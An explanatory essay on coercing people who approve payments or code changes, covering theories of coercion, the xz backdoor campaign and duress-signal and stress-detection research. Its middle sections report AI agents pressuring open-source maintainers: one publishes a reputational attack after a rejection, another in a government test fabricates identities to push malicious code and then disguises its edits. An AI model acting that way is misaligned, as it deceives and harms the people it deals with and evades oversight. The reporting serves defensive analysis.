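Even if dismissal would be wrong, Wertheimer would still ask whether the officer could reasonably have accepted it. Savings, another job offer or a working complaints process would make refusing easier, while a visa tied to the job would make it harder. Who created her predicament may also matter. The philosopher David Zimmerman imagines a destitute person on an island whose only offer of work pays barely enough to live on. He calls the offer coercive if the employer has prevented the person from leaving, for instance by stopping anyone from building boats. An employer would be in a similar position if it blocked the officer's attempts to find other work and then offered her a much-needed bonus for releasing the payment. Critics reply that only threats coerce, but the disagreement may be partly about what the word "coerce" means,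 since both sides can object to what the employer did beforehand.

The threat of violence is the clearest case of coercion, but the demand matters too. Wertheimer thinks a threatened beating could leave someone no choice but to sign a contract, though this might not be true of committing murder. Similarly, a threat that excuses approving a payment might not excuse an engineer who approves a change that will cut the power to a hospital. The demand mainly affects how much blame the engineer deserves. The organisation still needs to know about the threat, because an approval made under threat is not evidence that the change was safe.

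The caller who imitates the chief executive changes what the officer believes about the request without making the consequences of refusal worse for her. If she reviews the payment and is free to reject it, her approval is a real decision, though a mistaken one. If the caller adds that she will be dismissed for refusing, he may have coerced her as well as deceived her. He has no power to dismiss her, but for Nozick it is enough that she believes him.

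### What an investigator must establish

Four questions separate the versions:

| Question | Why it matters | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the approval? | It helps to distinguish a threat from a warning about events nobody involved controls | Messages and calls before the approval; who gained from it |
| What would refusal have cost? | It allows a comparison with what normally happens and with what ought to happen | The wording of the demand; company rules; what happened to people who refused before |
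| Was refusal possible? | An approver may have had no working way to refuse, or a safe way out | Whether the system accepted a rejection; whether anyone could have protected the approver |
| What did the approver know? | It separates deception from coercion, and shows whether the approver believed the threat | The screen as the approver saw it; what others had told them, and when |

The last two questions overlap. If the company had a confidential hotline that the officer had never heard of, refusal was safer than she thought. But it would be harsh to say she had an acceptable alternative, because she couldn't choose an option she didn't know about.

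The investigator must also establish that the threat made a difference, and a history of fatigue can make this hard. If an approver has released every payment for six months without reading it, they might have released this one without being threatened. But that history doesn't prove they would have, because a threat may lead someone who normally clicks through to look closely at a payment and then approve it only out of fear.

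Evidence of coercion can come from the coercer or the approver. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* distinguishes accounts that explain coercion by how the victim's situation changes from accounts that focus on the coercer. An investigator can look into the coercer's calls, emails and money, and into the approver's finances, family and what they believed. If someone made the threat in person and left no record, the approver may be the only witness, which is one reason to give approvers a covert way to signal duress.

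### The xz maintainer

Three recent cases show how these distinctions work outside a finance department. All involve maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a piece of open-source software. Merging a change is an approval, and for widely used software it can affect millions of computers. Many maintainers are unpaid volunteers, so nobody can fire them, but strangers can pressure them in public.

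XZ Utils is a set of data compression tools that Lasse Collin had maintained for years. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful changes. In *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Cox (2024) uses public emails and code to reconstruct what followed. In April 2022, a "Jigar Kumar" began complaining that Collin had not accepted one of Tan's changes, although Collin had already accepted four others. A "Dennis Ens" joined in the following month. In June, Kumar wrote that Collin had lost interest and that the project needed a new maintainer. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that this was an unpaid hobby project. Ens replied that he was sorry but that "the community desires more", and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work.

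By the end of 2022 Tan could add code directly. This was more valuable than any single approval because, as The Intercept (2024) notes, a co-maintainer didn't need anyone's approval. In February 2024 Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on some Linux systems. The developer Andres Freund discovered it a month later.

The emails, dates and malicious releases are well documented. Collin's page *xz backdoor* (Larhzu, 2024), published under his online handle, confirms that Tan created and signed the releases containing the backdoor. The claim that Kumar and Ens were invented is an inference. Their email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, and Cox concludes that they were probably fakes created to push Collin into giving Tan more control. Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research site, calls the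 identities fictitious without qualification.

We can also only infer that the pressure worked. Collin wrote that Tan might get a bigger role on 19 May 2022, after Kumar's first complaints but before the harshest emails. He may have been looking for help anyway. Only Collin could say how much the emails influenced him, and in August 2026 his page still promised an article on how the backdoor got into the releases.

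None of the emails Cox reproduces contains a threat in Wertheimer's sense. The nearest thing is Kumar's suggestion that Ens "fork" the project, or develop a separate copy. Anyone may do that with open-source software, so it would not have violated Collin's rights. If the senders were fakes, the campaign combined deception with social pressure. Tan's long record of useful work also gave Collin reason to trust him, which makes the case resemble undue influence. Similar attempts may have occurred elsewhere, since Openwall (2024) points to an April 2024 alert from two open-source foundations about a failed takeover attempt.

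### A public attack after a refusal

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project's policy requires a human who understands the change to be involved. The agent then researched him and published a post accusing him of being prejudiced, insecure and territorial. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes this as the agent's attempt to bully its way into the software by attacking his reputation. He did not give in, and the agent later apologised.

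The rejection, the post and the apology are public, but who was behind the attack is less certain. Activity records show that the agent published the post 8 hours into a 59-hour stretch of regular work. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that it was running on its own, though such records can't show what instructions it had. Its operator later came forward anonymously, denied ordering or reading the post, and released instructions telling the agent "Don't stand down" and to push back when necessary. After weighing this, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had directed it, and a 5% chance that a human had been posing as an AI. These are careful estimates, but they come from one person, who was the target of the attack.

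This was pressure short of coercion. Shambaugh approved nothing, so Nozick's fifth condition is not met. Even "attempted coercion" fits poorly, because the agent attacked him after he refused and had not warned him beforehand what would happen if he did. The post contained false claims, but the agent was not trying to trick him into accepting the code. The effect on other maintainers could be closer to coercion. Someone who has read about the attack may accept the next agent's code to avoid similar treatment, even though no one has threatened them, so an investigator who looked only for a threatening message would find nothing.

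### False identities in a government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported a more elaborate attempt that July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

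AISI describes false identities and pressure but no threat, so on its account this was attempted deception. The refusal prevented the approval, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI can't yet say how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. That uncertainty affects how to describe the agent's intentions more than what the maintainer faced. Most of the published facts come from AISI, which declined Scientific American's interview requests.

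The test conditions also limit what the results show about ordinary use. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In several runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the exercise as unsolvable within the intended limits, though agents misbehaved in some runs without that fault.

Investigators usually start by asking who wanted the approval. In this case they might have found no person who did, because AISI had set the agent a puzzle and nobody there wanted the malicious code approved. The maintainer didn't need to know who was behind the accounts, because the code itself gave a reason to refuse.

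## Covert signals that an approver is being forced

When a caller threatens a finance officer's family, she may be the only person who knows that her next approval is forced. A duress signal lets her alert someone while she appears to obey. The best-known kind is the panic password. The officer has two valid secrets, such as two PINs for releasing payments. Both bring up the same "approved" screen, but one also sends a silent alarm to people who can help. Many burglar alarms work this way, so a resident can still call for help when an intruder forces them to switch off the alarm.

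Stress sensors are designed to detect duress without the approver's help, but a panic password works only if the approver decides to use it. The password is more specific evidence of duress than a stress reading, because someone who isn't being forced has little reason to enter it on purpose. However, the system gets no warning if the approver forgets the password, doubts that anyone will respond, or decides that obeying is safer.

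### What a duress signal needs

A coercer may know the approval system well, especially if they work for the same company. Designers therefore assume that the coercer knows panic passwords exist and can watch the approver type. Only the passwords themselves are secret, and nothing about a password must reveal whether it raises the alarm.

The approver also has to remember, while frightened, a secret she may never have used. One solution is to derive it from her usual PIN or password. Clark and Hengartner, in *Panic Passwords* (2008), give the example of reversing the last two digits of a PIN, so that 4827 becomes 4872, which looks just as arbitrary. (One random PIN in ten ends in a repeated digit and would need a different rule.) Rearranging characters can fail when a password contains words. Harsha and Atallah, in *Duress Authentication via Partially Homomorphic Encryption* (2019), point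 out that moving the first letter of "Securepassword123" to the end produces something no one would choose as a password.

False alarms need to be very rare because approvals are so common. Suppose a company has 200 approvers who each release 20 payments a day, 250 days a year, for a total of a million approvals. If they enter the panic PIN by mistake once in 10,000 approvals, the company gets 100 false alarms a year. If someone coerces one of the approvers once every five years, and the approver always signals, only about one alarm in 500 is real. The staff who answer the alarms would then hardly ever see a real one, just as approvers hardly ever see a harmful request, and they might start to treat every alarm as a mistake.

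The response to a duress signal must not reveal that the approver sent one. An editorial on SQLServerCentral, a site for database administrators, suggests that people might not use a duress code if they expect it to lock the account immediately while the attacker is holding hostages. A phone call to check on the approver could be just as dangerous. Delaying every payment would give responders time without singling out the coerced one.

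### When two passwords are enough

Clark and Hengartner show that a system with two passwords, one normal and one for panic, works well only when a single alarm is enough to defeat the coercer. In one example, an intruder forces an employee to switch off the alarm at an office building and can't get away before the police arrive. Once the employee has entered the panic code, demanding the other code doesn't help the intruder. The intruder could still make the employee reveal both codes and choose one at random, which would avoid the alarm half the time. They think the remaining risk would deter most intruders.

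A real password and a panic password are not enough if the coercer can ignore the alarm and needs only one genuine success. Suppose a cash machine gives out marked notes when a customer enters the panic PIN. A robber who expects to escape before the police come only wants some unmarked notes, and can be sure of getting them by forcing a withdrawal with each of the customer's two PINs.

Whether a panic password scheme works depends on four things. The first is the coercer's goal. The second is how long the coercer can keep up the pressure, since a robber at a cash machine has minutes and an employer or partner may have months. The third is how the system reacts to the panic password, which the coercer may be able to see. The fourth is whether the scheme must also stop an approver who wants to prove that they obeyed. This would help against bribery, because if a bribed manager can't prove which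 password they used, the person paying can't be sure of getting a genuine approval.

Clark and Hengartner's alternatives mostly try to stop repeated demands from working:

| Scheme | What raises the alarm | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2P | One particular second password | Adds a silent alarm to an ordinary login | The coercer can demand both passwords |
| 2P-lock | One particular second password; using both within a set period also locks the account | A coercer in a hurry gains nothing from a second attempt | A patient coercer can outlast the lock |
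| P-Compliment | Anything except the real password | The approver never runs out of panic passwords | Every typing error raises the alarm |
| 5-Dictionary | Any five dictionary words except the approver's own five | The supply is still huge, but many typing errors are simply invalid | Nobody had measured how often a typing error makes another real word |
| 5-Click | Clicking other permitted areas in a series of five pictures | Works like 5-Dictionary, with pictures | The approver must remember five places and a rule for the permitted areas |

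In 2P-lock, the account locks whenever someone uses two different passwords, in either order. If only the panic password locked it, the coercer could work out which password was which. The protection is weaker when the coercer knows the approver recently logged in normally, because a password that then locks the account must be the panic one.

With an ordinary dictionary of 25,000 words, the 5-Dictionary scheme has about 10²² (25,000⁵) possible passwords. A coercer can't exhaust the approver's wrong answers, and a stranger is very unlikely to guess the right one. Five words seem a lot to type for every routine payment, but the scheme might suit an action that someone approves twice a year.

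An approver who is being forced to authorize a payment can enter a panic PIN instead of the usual one. If the panic PIN releases the payment and alerts the bank's fraud team, one alert may be enough to recover the money. If it quietly blocks the payment, the coercer can keep demanding new attempts until one works.

Another problem with blocking is that the coercer can usually check the result. A screen can falsely report that the payment has gone through, but the owner of the receiving account will see that no money has arrived. Clark and Hengartner describe a similar difficulty with a server that shows false data to anyone who enters a panic password. The false data has to look real and differ each time, or the coercer will notice that it repeats. They had no general solution.

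Password resets need the same protection, since a coercer who can make the approver request a new password doesn't need the old ones. For serious threats, Clark and Hengartner see no alternative to creating and resetting passwords somewhere the coercer can't follow, such as a bank branch.

### Several approvers under threat together

Dual authorization requires two people to approve an action before it proceeds, so a coercer must control both of them, which makes an alarm more likely. If each person has a 30% chance of sending a duress signal, whatever the others do, the chance that at least one signals is 51% with two approvers and 66% with three. But people threatened together may not decide independently, since one approver may hold back because an alarm would endanger the others.

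A coercer can also learn more from several victims, because those who cooperate can reveal what they know about the system. Stefanov and Atallah (2010) therefore set a stricter requirement in *Duress Detection for Authentication Attacks Against Multiple Administrators*. The coercer must be unable to tell which victims are cooperating, even when only some do.

In the system Harsha and Atallah describe, each user has an ordinary password and a keyword from a fixed list, such as the names of birds. Typing her own bird signals that all is well, and typing any other bird on the list raises the alarm. Under threat, an approver whose keyword is "heron" can type "sparrow", "owl" or any other listed bird, so she doesn't need to remember a second secret. A coercer who demands a list of possible keywords may get ten birds that don't include the right one. The list leaves out names that are easily confused,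 so a typing error usually produces an invalid word rather than an alarm.

This protects against typing errors better than against bad memory. An approver who comes back from a long holiday and guesses "owl" instead of "heron" raises a false alarm, and the system can't distinguish her mistake from a call for help.

Harsha and Atallah's 2019 design deals with a coercer who has an administrator's access and could look in the system's records for an alarm. It uses partially homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to perform some calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. For each user, the system stores an encrypted check number r and the encrypted inverse of the keyword k. When the user types a keyword k′, the system replaces r with

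r × k⁻¹ × k′

If k′ is the right keyword, k⁻¹ × k′ is 1 and r stays the same. Any other keyword changes r. For example, suppose we use only remainders after division by 11, r is 7, and the number for "heron" is 3. The inverse of 3 is 4, because 3 × 4 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 1.

| What the user types | Calculation | New check number |
|---|---|---|
| "Heron" (3) | 7 × 4 × 3 = 84 | 7, unchanged |
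| "Owl" (5) | 7 × 4 × 5 = 140 | 8, an alarm |
| "Heron" at the next login | 8 × 4 × 3 = 96 | 8, still an alarm |

An administrator sees only the encrypted values. These look different after every login, whether or not the check number has changed, because the encryption adds new randomness each time. An outside "duress authority", ideally the police or an alarm company, holds the decryption key and the original check numbers. It decrypts each value and treats a mismatch with the original as an alarm. As the last row shows, the authority can still find the alarm after a later normal login.

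This secrecy is a drawback in an approval workflow, because if the company's own software can't detect that the officer is under duress, it can't hold her payment or warn a colleague. The signal's usefulness then depends on how often the authority checks for it and what it does next. A daily check would help an investigator, but it would come too late to stop a payment that leaves within minutes.

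The design also can't hide the alarm from someone who already knows the officer's usual keyword. A stranger on the telephone probably wouldn't know it, but a colleague who has sat beside her for months might. This is a serious limitation for approvals, because each use of the keyword gives other people a chance to see it. Panic PINs have the same weakness.

### A signal in ordinary web traffic

An approver may want to call for help without entering a special password on the approval screen. In British venues that take part in the "Ask for Angela" campaign, someone who feels unsafe can ask for Angela, and trained staff will help them leave. *Ask for Alice* (Imanda and Rasmussen, 2023) presents an online equivalent for someone whose coercer can see the screen and monitor the network connection.

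When a browser opens a secure connection to a website, it sends a long random number. In this design, the user's software can replace that number with an encrypted distress message that looks random, so the coercer sees only a visit to an ordinary website. A participating website detects the message and passes it to a trusted coordination point, which may call the police or the user's employer.

The message contains a distress marker, the user's identifier and a tag that proves who sent it. These must fit into 127 bits, which the encryption turns into the 256-bit random number. With a 32-bit marker, about one ordinary connection in 4.3 billion would look like a distress message by chance. A website with 40,000 connections a second would get one such false match roughly every 30 hours. The coordination point would almost certainly reject it because the tag would be wrong.

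Those figures cover only mathematical coincidences, and a user who presses the wrong keys would still send a valid message by accident. Imanda and Rasmussen suggest a keyboard shortcut, a hidden icon or a duress password as triggers, but they leave the user interface to future work, although its design is the part most likely to determine how many false alarms occur.

The disguise is also imperfect, because the encrypted messages have a mathematical structure that, by Imanda and Rasmussen's count, only about a quarter of random numbers share. They argue that this doesn't help a coercer find one distress message among many ordinary connections. It could matter more to a coercer who cares about one particular connection. If the coercer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that it carries a distress message, finding the structure raises that chance to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.25), or about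 31%. A coercer watching one approval is in roughly this position, although most would lack the skill to run the check.

The website can covertly confirm that the message has arrived, for example by showing an advertisement that the user chose in advance. This is useful because a person with an ordinary panic password can't tell whether the alarm worked, and may take a greater risk because they wrongly believe that help is coming. Users must still enrol while the coercer is absent, and Imanda and Rasmussen stress that the system is unsuitable where they can't.

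### Fake votes and second votes

Researchers have studied coercion in much more detail for electronic voting than for approvals, because someone who votes from home may have a coercer watching. In 2005, Juels and colleagues proposed a solution that resembles a panic password. Each voter gets a real credential and can create fake ones that appear to work. A voter under threat uses a fake credential, and the system silently leaves that vote out of the count.

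In *E-Vote Your Conscience*, Merino, Azhir and colleagues (2024) tested fake credentials on people recruited in a suburban park in Boston. They introduced 120 participants to the credentials before a mock election. About 96% understood what they were for, and 53% said they would create some in a real election. However, 10% voted with a fake one by mistake.

In an approval workflow, a mistake like this would raise a false alarm. Such mistakes would probably be much rarer among people who enter the same PIN every day than among people using unfamiliar credentials once. But daily practice could also lead a frightened approver to enter the ordinary PIN out of habit. The study doesn't show how often that would happen, because nobody threatened the participants and they did everything in one session.

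Another approach lets people vote again later and counts only the later vote, but it fails if the coercer stays until voting closes. A system called Loki tried to solve this by using the voter's history of freely cast votes as the secret that distinguishes free votes from forced ones. *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias, 2026) found that a coercer could sometimes guess that history, especially early in an election, and supported this with data from Estonian elections. It also proved that in a large class of voting systems, which includes all the well-known designs, protection against last-minute coercion is impossible unless the voter and the authorities have agreed on a secret beforehand.

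The proof is about voting, but the reasoning probably applies to approvals too. If an approval takes effect immediately, the approver has no later chance to correct it, so all coercion is last-minute. The system therefore needs something that the approver knows and the coercer doesn't. Details that a colleague could guess, such as which payments she approved last week, would be a poor choice.

### Public evidence of coercion

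*Caveat Coercitor* (Grewal, Ryan and colleagues, 2013) describes a voting system that aims to reveal the extent of coercion rather than prevent it. A coerced voter can hand over their real credential, then use it at another time to vote for their preferred candidate on a device the coercer doesn't control. The system counts one vote per credential if all the votes cast with it are for the same candidate. If they are for different candidates, it counts none of them and adds the credential to a published total.

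Grewal and colleagues call this property coercion evidence, and it has two parts. The published total T must satisfy

C ≤ T ≤ C + D

where C is the number of coerced voters and D is the number who broke the voting rules, including any who cast conflicting votes on purpose. The total can therefore be too high, but not too low. The coercer must also be unable to tell whether a particular voter obeyed, which is why the published evidence doesn't identify anyone.

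In the paper's invented example, about 4.2 million of 48.8 million credentials, or 8.7%, have votes for more than one candidate. Officials would compare this number with the winner's lead. A lead of 5 million would be safe even if all of these cancelled votes had been meant for the runner-up, but with a lead of 3 million, coercion could have changed the result.

The system also catches what Grewal and colleagues call silent coercion, where someone steals a voter's credential and votes with it without the voter's knowledge. When the voter votes as usual, the two votes conflict. A box on the ballot for reporting coercion would miss these cases because the voter wouldn't know there was anything to report.

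A frightened voter who obeys completely and never casts a vote of their own produces no conflict. The formula still holds, because the definition of a coerced voter includes only people who also vote as they wish. But that person is coerced in the ordinary sense of the word, so the published total isn't an upper limit on coercion in that sense.

An approval workflow could borrow the idea of conflicting decisions. Suppose the finance officer can also record a decision on any payment from a device other than her work computer. If she releases a payment under threat and refuses it on the other device, the system stops the payment and counts a conflict. The same rule would help if a fraudster used her stolen password, provided that she saw the request and refused it. A company with 10,000 approvals and 12 conflicts in a month would know that at least some of its approvals needed investigating,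 though most of the conflicts might be mistakes or changes of mind.

The comparison with voting fails in three ways. Unlike a secret ballot, which is one of millions, an approval has a named approver and a visible result, so if the payment stops, the coercer knows that something went wrong and has an obvious suspect. An election can also survive thousands of forced votes if the winner's lead is large enough, while one forced approval can release all the money. Finally, voters have hours or days to find a private moment, but a payment may be gone in seconds.

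Requiring a second decision for every request would also double the approver's work and add to approval fatigue. If the second decision is optional, the count will miss anyone who doesn't dare or bother to make it.

Dishonest voters could falsely signal coercion by casting conflicting votes to discredit a close election, and Grewal and colleagues consider making this an offence. An approver has less to gain from faking coercion to stop a payment, since she could refuse it. But she might add a refusal after a careless or corrupt approval to make it look as though someone had forced her. Recording the time of each decision would make this harder, especially if the system accepted no refusals after the money had left.

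### Evidence from actual use

The research on these schemes consists mostly of design analysis and mathematical proofs, and doesn't show how often people under threat use duress signals or what happens to them afterwards. In 2008, Clark and Hengartner called for user studies and case studies. Harsha and Atallah say their 2019 system is likely to be easy to use under duress, but report no user tests. *ARMOR*, an October 2026 proposal for protecting stored passwords, suggests a duress password as a possible addition and states that it has not evaluated one.

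In 2009 the US Congress asked the Federal Trade Commission to study emergency PINs and alarm buttons that would let cash machine customers alert the police. The FTC (2010) had only anecdotal evidence and could draw no definite conclusion about whether either device affected crime. It also warned that the technology might be expensive, though no formal cost estimates existed. Alarm companies may have better field data, since their customers have used duress codes for years, but records from homes and shops would be little help in understanding the situation of an employee coerced by her own manager.

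*The Password You Hope You Never Use* (2025), a survey of 281 people, found that respondents wanted duress passwords for critical systems and institutions, where a successful attack could do great harm, and for personal accounts such as online banking. Payment approvals and changes to critical infrastructure would fit these preferences. The survey was about where people would use a duress password, so it doesn't show whether they would remember it in an emergency.

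Some researchers have begun to discuss their designs with people who face real threats. Social Foundations of Cryptography's *Raising an Alarm During Abductions* (2026) presents work on covert alarms to people in Kenya, where security forces abducted people during the protests against the 2024 Finance Bill. The Kenyans' experience could show which design assumptions are unrealistic, such as that the victim has a free hand or a working telephone.

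An organisation could test part of a scheme by asking approvers, months after enrolment and without warning, to send the duress signal in what they are told is a drill. It could then record how many remember the signal and whether the alarm reaches the right person. If all 60 people in a drill succeed, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 5%. The rate would probably be higher under a real threat, which no employer can ethically recreate.

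## Inferring coercion from stress, behaviour and circumstances

A duress signal works only if a frightened person remembers it and dares to use it. Several research groups have therefore looked for signs of coercion that don't depend on the approver's help, such as sweating fingers or a change in typing. Banks trying to stop fraud also look at circumstances, for example whether a customer is on the phone while making a large transfer.

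### Sweating fingers

Stress makes people sweat slightly, so their skin conducts electricity better, and a sensor on the fingers detects the change within seconds. Gupta and Gao, in *Fighting Coercion Attacks in Key Generation using Skin Conductance* (2010), used this effect to design a system that is meant to fail to generate a user's cryptographic key when they are frightened. While a new user is calm, the system takes a series of ten-second recordings and turns each into a row of 50 zeros and ones. The values that stay the same across recordings point to the right pieces of the key. Under stress some of these values flip, so the system selects wrong pieces and the key fails. The user also speaks a password, which makes it harder for a calm stranger to take their place.

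A robber who knows that fear keeps the lock from opening has little reason to threaten anyone, but one who doesn't know may refuse to believe a bank manager who says the lock won't open because she is afraid. Gupta and Gao acknowledge that the scheme could endanger users if attackers didn't know about it, but they leave that problem aside.

The researchers tested the idea by putting students under stress, since they could not threaten them with real violence. In the first experiment, participants looked at pleasant pictures and then watched a horror film while a fake heartbeat sped up. In the second, they typed sentences after being warned that pressing the Alt key would crash the computer and destroy the data. The computer restarted after three minutes whatever they did, and a researcher came in and accused them of pressing the key. Some apologised, and a few confessed to pressing it, though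 they may not have done so.

The accusation worked better than the film, which barely frightened some people. In the second experiment, at one setting, the system wrongly accepted 3.2% of the recordings from stressed participants (the paper calls these false positives) and wrongly rejected 2.2% of those from calm ones. With voice added, it accepted between 6% and 22% of the attempts it should have stopped, depending on the setting.

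These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The 3.2% and 2.2% come from one of many settings that Gupta and Gao tried on the same recordings. The calm recordings used for testing came from the same sitting as those used for enrolment, in a quiet, temperature-controlled room, whereas an approver might release a payment months after enrolling. The calm part also always came first, so anything that changes skin conductance over a session would look like stress. The results also exclude four of the 43 participants, who pulled off the sensors when they became nervous.

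A second experiment came closer to a coerced approval. *Coercion Resistance in Authentication Responsibility Shifting* (Gupta, Ding and Gao, 2012) is about people who vouch for a colleague locked out of an account, since an attacker might threaten the helper instead of the account's owner. One researcher gave each of 29 students the password to her laptop. Another played a rude classmate, and the students saw him copying passwords from her computer. He later came back, told her to leave the room, demanded the password from the student and threatened to complain to his professor.

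About 86% of the students said they had felt nervous, and the rest were neutral. At one setting, the system accepted 3.1% of the recordings made under pressure and rejected 1.7% of the calm ones. However, only four of the 29 students gave in. The sensors registered all four as nervous, but the error rates come mostly from the 25 who refused. The evidence about people who comply under pressure, as a coerced approver does, is limited to those four students, and the pressure was a threat to tell a professor.

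The experiment also didn't test ordinary friction. Students were calm while they watched scenery to soothing music, and under pressure while a stranger argued with them. Nobody tested how their skin reacted when a friendly colleague asked a favour in a hurry, so the system may partly have detected conversation. The reaction was larger on average than in the 2010 study, but Gupta and colleagues warn that its strength hasn't been shown to measure how nervous a person is. A sensor may therefore be unable to distinguish an argument from a death threat.

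### A login that plays music

*Chill-Pass* (Wolotsky, Husain and Choe, 2016) proposed a login based on music that gives the user chills. The user listens to a one-minute extract while sensors record heart rate and brain waves, and the system compares the readings with an earlier recording. Stress should distort the response to the music, so a user under threat should fail to log in.

The researchers simulated 100 login attempts by comparing recordings from five students with one another. The system accepted all five genuine attempts and 7 of the 80 by impostors, which gives the reported accuracy of 91.76%. With only five genuine attempts, the true rejection rate for genuine users could plausibly be as high as 45%.

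The accuracy figure leaves out 15 attempts in which the right person listened to the wrong music, ten of which the system accepted. It seems to have recognised people largely by how their bodies normally behave and to have been less sensitive to what they were feeling at the time, which is a bad sign for a method meant to detect fear.

Wolotsky and colleagues never tested whether it does. They considered it unethical to threaten participants, and thought that inducing extreme stress could also do harm and was largely unnecessary because earlier research had linked stress to changes in the body. Their ethical reasons are good, but that research can't show how often this system would accept a frightened user, and the paper's claim that the system guarantees against coercion has no experimental support.

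### Typing and mouse movements

Finger sensors and headsets would be a nuisance in most offices, but approvers already use a keyboard and a mouse. Some studies have found that stress affects how people type. *Early Detection of Mental Stress Using Advanced Neuroimaging and Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review, describes a study in which 79% of participants pressed the keys harder under stress, though they typed no faster or slower. Ordinary keyboards would miss this change because they don't measure pressure.

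Larger experiments have found little evidence that typing or mouse use reveals stress. In *Does Peoples' Keyboard Typing Reflect Their Stress Level?*, Freihaut and Göritz had 53 people in a laboratory and 924 online type set texts under high or low stress. Across 11 typing features, they found only a few isolated links with stress. In *Tracking stress via the computer mouse?*, Freihaut, Göritz and colleagues (2021) gave 994 people four mouse tasks and found no clear, systematic relationship. Participants in both studies reported different levels of stress in the two conditions, so the lack of a clear pattern wasn't simply because nobody felt stressed.

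Researchers at ETH Zurich had more success in a simulated office. According to European Scientist's *how you type on the computer shows how stressed you are*, they watched 90 people plan meetings and analyse data, and interrupted some of them with chat messages and an interview. *An interpretable machine learning approach to multimodal stress detection* reports that models based on mouse and keyboard data reached an average F1 score of 0.625 for how stressed people felt. (F1 combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right, and a perfect model scores 1.) This suggests some connection between stress and how people use a mouse and keyboard, but the score is far too low to justify accusing anyone.

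In real offices, changes in how people type or move a mouse can have causes other than stress. *Computer Mouse Movements as an Indicator of Work Stress* followed people at work for seven weeks and found that stress was associated with a change in how they traded speed against accuracy. It also notes that a difficult task could cause both the stress and the unusual movements. *An Investigation into Keystroke Dynamics and Heart Rate Variability* (2021) adds that injury, tiredness and distraction alter typing too. In *One does not fit all* (2025), Naegelin, Weibel and colleagues collected eight weeks of data from 36 office workers because earlier results were mixed and few came from real workplaces.

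Approvals make the problem harder because they produce little data. Releasing a payment may take only a click and a four-digit PIN. To collect enough typing to analyse, an employer would need to monitor the approver all day, and would learn at best that she was stressed that afternoon, not whether she was coerced.

### Stress as a sign of guilt

The same readings can support an accusation against the approver. *Insider Threat Detection Based on Stress Recognition Using Keystroke Dynamics* (Sultanov and Kogos, 2020) assumes that employees feel stressed while they misuse a company's computers, and looks for that stress in their typing. Eight students acted out three ordinary office jobs and three kinds of misconduct, such as stealing salary data or secretly altering a document on the boss's computer. Only the misconduct had a time limit, so a program that seemed to detect it may just have been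 detecting hurry.

Wolotsky and colleagues suggest the opposite use, in which a stress reading would help to check an employee's claim that someone forced them. A calm reading would then count against the employee. An employer who accepted both ideas could suspect a threatened finance officer of theft if she was nervous and of lying about the threat if she was calm.

She might well be calm. A manager may keep up the threats against a subordinate for months, and by the tenth forced payment she may be resigned to it. The two skin conductance studies give no evidence either way, because the pressure in them lasted for only part of a single session. If the threats began before she enrolled, her "calm" recordings would already include the fear that the system is supposed to detect.

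Many approvers would be nervous even without being coerced, perhaps because it is the last day of the quarter, they are approving their first million-euro payment, or they are getting divorced that week. Gupta and Gao tested their system only on calm and frightened people, and expected it to reject honest users more often if they were happy, sad or angry. Knowing that a nervous reading will block an urgent payment also gives an approver another reason to be nervous.

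### One correct alarm in a thousand

Even an accurate detector would be wrong most of the time, because coercion is so rare. Suppose that someone coerces 1 approval in 100,000, and that a detector flags 95% of coerced approvals and 1% of free ones. The odds that a flagged approval is coerced are

odds after the alarm = odds before × (catch rate / false alarm rate)

The detector multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.01 = 95, which raises them from 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 1,050. Now suppose that the organisation first picks out approvals with suspicious circumstances, such as a supplier's new bank details combined with a director's personal demand for speed, and that 1 in 200 of these is coerced. The figures below are for an invented bank with 20 million approvals:

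| | Detector on every approval | Detector on suspicious approvals only |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals checked | 20,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Coerced approvals among them | 200 | 100 |
| Coerced approvals flagged | 190 | 95 |
| Free approvals flagged | 199,998 | 199 |
| Share of alarms that are right | About 1 in 1,050 | 32% |

Staff could investigate 294 alarms, but hardly 200,000. However, half of the coerced approvals happened in unremarkable circumstances, so the detector never checked them.

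Most of the improvement comes from the circumstances, which multiplied the odds that an approval was coerced by about 500, compared with 95 for the detector. The detector is still useful as a second step, because without it staff would have to investigate all 20,000 suspicious approvals to find the 100 coerced ones.

That benefit depends on the false alarm rate staying at 1%, which is unlikely. Changed bank details and an impatient director also make approvers nervous when they are deciding freely. If the detector flags 10% of the free approvals in the suspicious group, it produces 1,990 false alarms instead of 199, and only about 1 alarm in 22 is correct.

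Better sensors wouldn't easily solve this. A detector that checks every approval can wrongly flag only about 1 free approval in 105,000 if half of its alarms are to be right. To show that it was that accurate, an experimenter would need to record about 315,000 free approvals without a false alarm. The error rates reported for skin conductance, 3.2% and 2.2%, come from a few dozen students. At those rates, only about 1 alarm in 2,270 would be right.

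### What a bank can see during a payment

Banks have far more experience using circumstances as evidence, because criminals so often trick customers into sending money. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) counts 248,070 such cases in the UK in 2025, with losses of £576.4 million. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, uses these figures to argue that technology and telecoms companies should share the cost, so it has reason to present the banks' efforts favourably.

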